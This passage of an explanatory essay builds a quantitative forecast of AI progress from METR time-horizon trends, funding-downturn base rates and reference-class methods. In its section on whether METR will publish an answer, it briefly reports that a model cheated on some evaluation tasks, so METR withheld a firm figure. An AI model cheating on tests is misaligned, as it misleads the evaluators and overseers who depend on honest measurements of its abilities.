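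Longer essays have mixed records too. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its eight main predictions on track, two open, two too early to grade, and one wrong, that open-source models would fade. By its own grading, the State of AI Report has been fully right on 33 of 69 forecasts, or 48%, down from 53% a year earlier. Only about two of its ten forecasts for 2026 came true in full.

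### Claims that AI had hit a wall

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Days later Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text, had levelled off. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said this confirmed that language models had reached diminishing returns.

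A second round of doubts about AI progress followed the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, which disappointed many users. Within a week, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in a New Yorker essay what would happen if AI did not get much better.

| Date of the claims | Measure | Level at about that time | Later level |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | FrontierMath | 2% | 40.7% at the end of 2025 |
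| November 2024 | OSWorld | 24.5% | 72.6% at the end of 2025 |
| August 2025 | METR's time horizon | 2 hours 17 minutes (GPT-5) | About 12 hours by March 2026 |

More than half of the gain on FrontierMath came when OpenAI announced its o3 model, within about six weeks of the November 2024 claims. After GPT-5, METR's time horizon grew about fivefold in seven months, though METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The best scores on ARC-AGI-2 also rose steeply in those twelve months. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed from October 2025, two months after the second round of claims.

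Sutskever's claim was narrower than the others and may have been right. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier, though they were very unsure. Progress continued because laboratories found other ways to improve their models, mainly by using reinforcement learning to train them to reason through problems, so it was a mistake to conclude from a limit on one method that AI progress as a whole would stall.

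These claims failed while spending on compute was rising steeply. Their failure is good evidence that a disappointing model does not mean a stall, but it provides little evidence about what happens when that spending stops growing.

### The best record on each side

Among people who expected fast progress, Kokotajlo and Lifland made the most accurate detailed forecasts. Progress still ran at only 65% of the pace they predicted, so a year of progress in their scenario took about a year and a half. Someone who predicted a stall in August 2025 missed nearly all of the following year's progress, while forecasts like Musk's overestimated progress by as much.

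The forecasters who said progress was hitting a wall have no comparable record on the main measures. The strongest cautious forecaster is FutureSearch (2025), which contributed to the timeline behind *AI 2027* but predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as its co-forecasters did. Six months later, FutureSearch cited Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who answered a question about the bottlenecks for AI agents with "Actually making it work."

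By early 2026 the evidence favoured FutureSearch. SWE-bench scores had disappointed, AI was speeding up programmers less than the scenario had assumed, and Kokotajlo had moved his median to 2029. Since April the evidence has moved the other way. FutureSearch's forecast has not come due and, unlike the claims that progress had hit a wall, has not yet been refuted.

### Trend extrapolation and its error

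No group in the 2022 tournament beat the rule of continuing the trend, and that rule's error can also be measured. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested it on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each past date, they extended the recent trend using only earlier data, then compared the forecast with what happened. They made more than 6,000 forecasts this way, up to 20 years ahead.

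They worked with the logarithm of cost, so that a steady percentage fall becomes a straight line. Each year the logarithm changes by an average amount plus a random shock of typical size K. For a forecast t years ahead, based on m years of data, the variance of the error is proportional to t + t²/m:

variance ≈ K² × (t + t²/m)

The first term comes from the random shocks, which add up year after year. The second arises because the forecaster estimates the average rate from a limited record, and any error in that estimate grows with every year ahead. A forecast ten years ahead from 5 years of data has t + t²/m = 10 + 20 = 30. With 30 years of data, it is about 13.3, so the typical error is a third smaller.

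Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar panels, whose price had fallen by about 10% a year and stood at $0.82 per watt in 2013. They had 33 years of price changes, and K was 0.15. For 2030, 17 years ahead:

- The central forecast is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about $0.15 per watt.
- t + t²/m = 17 + 17²/33, or about 25.8.
- The standard deviation is 0.15 × √25.8, or about 0.76 on the logarithmic scale, a factor of 2.1 in either direction.

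There is about a two-in-three chance that the price in 2030 will be between $0.07 and $0.32. A return to $0.82 would mean the forecast missed by 2.2 standard deviations, which has a chance of about 1%. Farmer and Lafond put the chance at about 5%, because the squared errors in their tests were about twice as large as the simple formula predicts. Good and bad years tended to come in runs. Progress was also slightly slower than the trend suggested in forecasts many years ahead, but for forecasts up to 11 years ahead, Farmer and Lafond could not rule out that this was random.

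Technologies that improved faster were also harder to predict. Farmer and Lafond's fitted line gives K as about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement in the logarithm. On that scale, METR's time horizon has grown by about 1.29 a year in the long run, faster than any of the 53 technologies improved. Extending the line to that speed gives a K of about 1, so with seven years of data, a forecast would typically be off by a factor of about 3 one year ahead and about 8 three years ahead. The central three-year forecast is a 48-fold rise, and if it were too high by a factor of 8, the actual rise would still be sixfold. These figures are rough because the line was fitted to costs rather than time horizons and is extended beyond its data.

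Extrapolation also carries forward any error in the starting measurement. Lifland and colleagues project when the Automated Coder will arrive from how much AI speeds up programmers. They subtract one from the speed-up, so that no help counts as zero, and double the remainder every five months until the full speed-up reaches 20-fold. Kokotajlo's starting estimate was a twofold speed-up in August 2026, which puts the arrival in May 2028. But a METR study had measured a speed-up of 1.04-fold to 1.2-fold, which METR thought was too low, and Anthropic's staff had estimated fourfold. Starting from 1.2 moves the arrival to May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to September 2027.

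### Why an S-curve looks exponential until it bends

Many technologies improve along an S-curve, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, and finally levels off at a ceiling. The usual formula is

h = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − T)))

where h is the level at time t, L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate and T is the midpoint, when h reaches half of L. Well before the midpoint, the curve is almost identical to an exponential with growth rate k. It falls below that exponential by the fraction h/L. At 1% of the ceiling it is 1% lower, and at 10% of the ceiling it is 10% lower.

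If METR's time horizon followed an S-curve with a ceiling of 2,000 hours, about a working year, it would be 1.4% below the exponential at 27 hours. With a ceiling of 200,000 hours, it would be about 0.01% below. METR's estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two or more, so no analysis of the data could distinguish these ceilings from each other or from unlimited growth. The percentage growth rate would also fall only by the fraction of the ceiling already reached, so it would be just a quarter lower when the horizon was two doublings short of the ceiling.

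METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it did not fit an S-curve partly because small differences in the early data produce very different ceilings. METR also says it has seen no sign of slowing, but this is a weaker reason, since an S-curve shows no slowing before it bends. In a reanalysis, Fithian criticizes METR's work in other respects but does not dispute that growth has been exponential so far.

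In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time-horizon data in February 2026 and put its midpoint at 6 June 2025. Such a curve levels off at twice its midpoint value. The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and 2 hours 17 minutes in August, so the ceiling was at most about four and a half hours. Within weeks METR had measured a model at about 12 hours, and even the lower end of the confidence interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling.

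The S-curve had fitted the earlier data far better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 against 340. Ge and colleagues warned that the comparison was unfair. Their curve has one more adjustable number, and they fitted the curve to minimise errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimised errors in the horizon's logarithm. Errors in the horizon itself depend mostly on the last few models, so the S-curve followed those models closely.

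Their second model multiplies two S-curves, one for an AI model's basic abilities and one for its reasoning. The first has its midpoint in November 2024, the month of the earlier claims that progress had hit a wall, and the second in June 2026. The forecast matched METR's until about July 2026 and then levelled off. Kinniment and colleagues have since reported 27 hours, on harder tasks, so the first evidence after the forecasts diverged went against the plateau.

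Ge and colleagues did not rule out continued exponential growth. They also proved that a series of overlapping S-curves can keep total progress growing rapidly until the last one passes its midpoint. In their view, whether progress stalls depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives, which no one can predict by fitting a curve. AI systems that speed up AI research might be such a breakthrough.

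A useful forecast of a slowdown names a date and a limit that people can measure separately. The argument that exponential growth cannot last forever gives no date, because it is true at every point on an S-curve, including the years before the fastest gains. Flattening scores are also poor evidence, because any percentage score must level off as it nears 100%. *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, gave both a limit and a date. It put growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. METR's November figures still showed the faster pace, so if the prediction is right, the slowdown will probably come in 2027. A cut in compute spending would be another such limit, and it would show up in chip orders and company budgets before it affected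 time horizons.

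## Combining the evidence into one forecast

The question for this worked forecast is whether METR will measure a time horizon of more than one working month (167 hours) for a public model released by the end of 2028. METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The answer is yes if METR publishes a central estimate above 167 hours by 31 March 2029, or if it reports that a model is beyond the range of its tasks and that range extends past 167 hours.

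Kinniment and colleagues reported a horizon of 27 hours on 20 November 2026. Reaching 167 hours would take 2.6 doublings, or one every 294 days over the 772 days that remained. METR's long-run trend is one every 196 days, so progress could slow to two thirds of that pace and the horizon would still reach 167 hours in time.

The forecast needs four probabilities:

- that a severe funding downturn happens
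- that a public model reaches a month without one
- that a public model reaches a month despite one
- that METR publishes an estimate that settles the question

### What reference-class forecasting recommends

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky set out the method behind most advice on the outside view, and the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned it into a routine for large building projects. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells Kahneman's example of a team in Israel that was writing a school curriculum. Its members guessed they would need 18 to 30 months. When someone asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done, he recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished after eight years. The expert had known the base rate but had not used it in his own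 guess.

In Flyvbjerg's routine, the forecaster finds a class of similar past projects, works out how their results were spread, and places the new project within that spread. The class should be large enough to give meaningful statistics and similar enough to the new project for a fair comparison.

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), which Flyvbjerg co-wrote, adds a correction for the forecaster's own judgement:

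corrected estimate = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

Here r runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the forecaster's past estimates have matched results. Suppose a planner expects a railway to cost $4 billion, similar railways cost $7 billion on average, and r is 0.6. The corrected estimate is 7 + 0.6 × (4 − 7), or $5.2 billion.

The first practical use was in 2004, on a tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for surprises, for a total of about £319 million. Reviewers compared the line with 46 similar rail projects and put the cost at £357 million, with an even chance of going over. Cutting that risk to 20% would have required a budget of £400 million.

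Flyvbjerg's evidence comes from projects whose planners gained from promising low costs, so his corrections nearly always make a forecast more pessimistic. Forecasts of AI benchmarks in 2021 and 2022, however, mostly underestimated progress. The useful part of his method for AI is moving a forecast towards the average for similar past cases, whether it starts above or below that average. Flyvbjerg also accepts that the outside view can miss unprecedented results, and that good comparisons are hard to find for unfamiliar technologies.

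According to *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), an unbiased inside view should either match the outside view or come with very strong evidence for the difference. Adjusting the estimate without objective evidence can reintroduce the original bias.

### The chance of reaching a month without a downturn

The natural reference class is the earlier history of METR's series, which has averaged about 1.9 doublings a year since 2019. The inside view, based on the latest models, gives 3.3. Nobody has measured r for forecasts of this kind, so 0.5 is a judgement based on the mixed record of Cotra and other forecasters. The corrected pace is 1.9 + 0.5 × (3.3 − 1.9), or 2.6 doublings a year.

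That is one doubling every 140 days, close to the 131 days METR measured for the period since 2023. METR's older task set gave 165 days for the same period, so the number depends on the tasks.

At 2.6 doublings a year, the horizon would reach about 1,200 hours by the end of 2028, seven times the question's threshold. With seven years of data and a forecast 2.1 years ahead, Farmer and Lafond's formula for errors in technology trends gives a typical error of a factor of about 5.2. The chance of a shortfall of more than sevenfold is about 12%, so the probability of reaching the threshold is 88%. Allowing for the larger errors in Farmer and Lafond's own tests lowers that probability to about 80%. The forecast uses 85%.

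### The chance of a severe downturn

A severe downturn here means that venture funding for AI and the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, added together, fall by more than half from one year to the next, in either 2027 or 2028. Two reference classes give different answers:

- Single branches of AI, such as computer vision, lost more than half of their funding in 14 of 84 yearly comparisons. That is one in six a year, or 31% over two years.
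- AI as a whole had no such fall in 12 yearly comparisons. Zero is too low an estimate from so few cases. A common correction adds one success and one failure, which gives 1 in 14 a year, or 14% over two years.

AI as a whole looks like the better match, because the question is about the whole field's money. But companies that build frontier models now take most of AI's venture funding, so the field behaves more like a single branch than it used to. Giving the whole-field class two thirds of the weight and the branches one third gives a forecast of 20%. One reason not to go higher is that both classes cover only private investment, and spending by large profitable companies is probably steadier.

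When reference classes give different rates, a weighted average is better than picking whichever class suits the forecaster, provided the forecaster bases the weights on how similar each class is to the case being forecast and writes them down before seeing the answer. Some classes should get no weight. For example, companies met only about 10% of their dated AI promises on time, but that rate doesn't apply here because those dates came from people raising money, and nobody promised investors this result.

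The odds of a stock-market crash provide a check on the 20% estimate. If the chance of a crash is 53%, and a severe funding downturn follows 30% of crashes and 3% of other periods, the chance of a downturn is 0.53 × 0.30 + 0.47 × 0.03, or about 17%. The 30% and 3% are judgements, so the agreement is only mildly reassuring.

### The chance of reaching a month despite a downturn

This figure comes from the rule of Whitfill and colleagues, with compute growing at about a third of its former rate, as it would if spending on chips halved. The date of the cut matters as much as its size, because laboratories would keep progressing at the old pace until it took effect.

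If growth slows at the start of 2028, the horizon reaches about 360 hours by the end of that year, and the error formula gives a 68% chance that it passes 167 hours. If growth slows in mid-2027, the horizon reaches about 190 hours, and the chance is 53%. The average of the two chances is about 60%. The rule leaves out any contribution from AI systems doing research, so 60% is too low if that contribution is large. The rule also leaves out the possibility that investors withdrew because progress had already slowed, which makes 60% too high.

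### Whether METR will publish an answer

A model could reach a one-month horizon without METR publishing a measurement of it. Over the 14 months to May 2026, METR added measurements about once a month but skipped several notable models. Only five of the 228 tasks in use at that time took people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

Month-long tasks take a lot of work to build and time. If METR had three people attempt each of 20 such tasks, the timing alone would take five years of skilled work. METR could instead estimate the times, as it already does for most long tasks, but the results would be less precise.

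Cheating is another obstacle. In June 2026, METR declined to give a firm time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. Metavert puts it at about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 71 hours if METR discards those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

A model could also miss the deadline because it has to be public by then. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It recorded that view on 23 September, before the model's release, and published it on 9 November. A developer that finishes a model in November 2028 and then tests it for seven weeks could miss the deadline.

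METR has replaced or extended its tasks twice in 2026, so it clearly wants to keep measuring. If a public model reaches a one-month time horizon, the forecast gives an 85% chance that METR will publish an estimate that settles the question. That figure is a judgement, and no base rate supports it.

### The arithmetic

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Severe funding downturn in 2027 or 2028 | 20% | Two base rates, weighted by judgement |
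| A public model reaches a month, no downturn | 85% | Trend model, with r chosen by judgement |
| A public model reaches a month, severe downturn | 60% | Compute model, with the start date chosen by judgement |
| METR publishes an estimate that settles it | 85% | Judgement |

The first three numbers give the chance that a public model reaches a one-month horizon:

0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.68 + 0.12 = 0.80

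Multiplying by the chance that METR publishes the result gives the forecast:

0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68

So the chance that the capability arrives is 80%, which is the figure to use for understanding AI. Someone betting on the question should use 68%, the chance that it resolves yes.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the rest alone. Each range covers values that an informed person might defend.

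| Input | Range | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| METR publishes an estimate | 65% to 95% | 52% to 76% |
| Success without a downturn | 70% to 97% | 58% to 76% |
| Success despite a downturn | 45% to 90% | 65% to 73% |
| Chance of a severe downturn | 40% to 5% | 64% to 71% |

Funding affects the forecast least. Even someone certain of a severe downturn would forecast 51%, because chips that companies have already bought will keep working and the deadline is only two years away. The forecast depends most on whether one small organisation keeps its measurements up to date. Allowing the question to be resolved with a second source, such as another tester's estimate, would remove much of that risk.

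The starting figure of 27 hours is also uncertain, because METR treats its average human times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed by up to a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

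Most of the factor of 2.3 cancels out of the forecast. If METR's human times are wrong in the same way in 2026 and 2028, both measurements shift together and the published figure still passes 167 hours on the same date. The error affects the forecast only if METR corrects its method in between. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also distort the doubling time.

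### A sceptic and an optimist

A sceptic might expect the horizon to return to its long-run pace after a one-off speed-up, and might think a bust more likely than the base rates suggest. An optimist might accept the finding, which Mowshowitz stresses, that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before, with no bottleneck in sight.

| Input | Sceptic | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
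| Severe downturn | 35% | 10% |
| Success without a downturn | 70% | 97% |
| Success despite a downturn | 45% | 90% |
| METR publishes an estimate | 85% | 85% |
| Forecast | 52% | 82% |

Except for the optimist's 90%, the success rates come from the same error formula as before, applied to the long-run pace for the sceptic and the recent pace for the optimist. The 90% reflects a judgement that AI researchers could make up for most of the missing compute.

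If the sceptic adopts only the optimist's view of the funding risk, the forecast rises from 52% to 57%. If the sceptic keeps the 35% chance of a bust but adopts the optimist's two success rates, it rises to 80%. They disagree mainly about what drives progress, so arguing about whether AI is a bubble would not bring them much closer together. If the recent speed-up lasts and AI labour can replace compute, funding hardly matters by 2028.

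### Harder targets

The sceptics with the best recent evidence make a different argument, about work outside benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) takes the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time and compares estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the extrapolated length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

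Part of that gap may come from the 80% standard. Suppose 15% of the tasks that staff give an agent are impossible as written. The agent must then succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, even if the tasks are short. Naam answers this objection in an addendum, but even a large correction would leave performance on real work well behind performance on benchmarks.

His evidence has a large effect on the forecast for OpenAI's own research tasks but barely affects the one for METR's tasks. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of about three hours. Reaching 167 hours from there takes 5.8 doublings instead of 2.6. With the same assumed pace and error formula, the chance of reaching that horizon by the end of 2028 is 47% without a downturn and 17% with one.

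| Target for the end of 2028 | No downturn | Severe downturn | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month on METR's tasks | 85% | 60% | 80% |
| One month on OpenAI's own research tasks | 47% | 17% | 41% |
| Anthropic reports an operating profit in every quarter of 2028 | 60% | 35% | 55% |
| US output per hour grows at least one point a year faster than in the decade before ChatGPT | 13% | 5% | 11% |

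All four rows leave out the risk that nobody publishes the figure. The second row is probably generous, because Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

The probability in the profit row is a judgement, based on Anthropic coming within $0.57 billion of breaking even in the third quarter of 2026. Profit is an odd measure of progress, because a laboratory can increase it by doing less research. Cutting research compute spending by about 12% from its first-half rate would have covered Anthropic's loss. Requiring OpenAI to be profitable as well would lower the chance to perhaps 5%, since OpenAI expects to use up $278 billion of cash between 2026 and 2030.

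The last row multiplies three probabilities: that the capability arrives, that companies reorganise enough work around it in time, and that the effect is large enough to appear in national statistics. Without a downturn, these are 85%, 30% and 50%. With one, they are 60%, 15% and 50%. The second and third are judgements, and output per hour could also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. The second is low partly because no model met the standard of an employee in the office test that Hong reported.

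### When to change the forecast

A new record should raise the forecast only if it exceeds what the forecast already assumed. At 2.6 doublings a year, METR's longest measured time horizon should be about 80 hours on 1 July 2027. A reading of 80 hours on that date would be three times today's record but should barely change the 68% forecast.

Each row below shows the recalculated forecast after changing one of the four inputs, either by Bayes' rule or by rerunning the trend. The size of each change is approximate.

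| Indicator | How often it appears | Change to look for | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's best horizon for a public model | About monthly up to May 2026 | 40 hours or less on 1 July 2027 | 54% |
| | | 100 hours or more on that date | 75% |
| METR's task set | No schedule, two changes in 2026 | METR adds tasks longer than a month | 76% |
| | | METR drops the measure | Under 10% |
| Epoch AI's capability index | As Epoch tests new models | Yearly gains halve for six months | 61% |
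| Capital spending of the four cloud companies | Quarterly | Two quarters in a row below $150 billion | 62% |
| Crunchbase's AI venture total | Quarterly | Halves again | 67% |
| Prediction error of base models | No schedule | Falls faster while the other measures do not | 68% |

The last row uses a new kind of evidence: published results on how well 13 of OpenAI's base models, the versions before later training, predict a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's estimate that prediction error has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Neither Epoch's index nor METR's own shows a matching jump.

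METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use long answers to work through a problem, and that this skill can raise benchmark scores without lowering prediction error. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, says reinforcement learning brought large gains in capability with almost no change in prediction error. Models can therefore improve while prediction error barely changes, and a fall in prediction error may take time to become useful. The forecast should stay at 68% until one of the other measures changes.

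### Common errors

The easiest mistake is counting the same evidence twice. METR's faster doubling time, the doubled pace at Anthropic and the earlier dates from the AI Futures Project all reflect largely the same acceleration. Suppose each piece of evidence is twice as likely if the acceleration lasts than if it doesn't. Treating the three as independent would raise an 85% estimate to 98%, while treating them as one would raise it to 92%. The trend model also already includes half of the acceleration through r. Falling spending by cloud companies and falling sales at Nvidia are likewise one event, because the cloud companies buy Nvidia's chips.

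A second error is to treat share prices as a measure of capability. Based on the record of past industries, a 20% fall in chip shares raises the chance of a full crash from 53% to about 68%. By the earlier cross-check, that raises the chance of a severe funding downturn by about four points and lowers the forecast from 68% to 67%. Someone who cut the forecast to 50% because AI seemed to be in trouble would be making this error.

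Forecasters also change the question once they know the result. If METR gave a model in 2028 the same three figures it gave GPT-5.6 Sol (11, 71 and 270 hours), only the last would give a yes, and each side would find reasons to prefer its own number. The rules should say in advance that only an estimate METR endorses counts, and that three unendorsed figures count as no estimate. Sceptics could make the same mistake by objecting to a yes because the model still can't do office work. That objection is fair, but it belongs in a separate question, with its own probability written down before the result is known.
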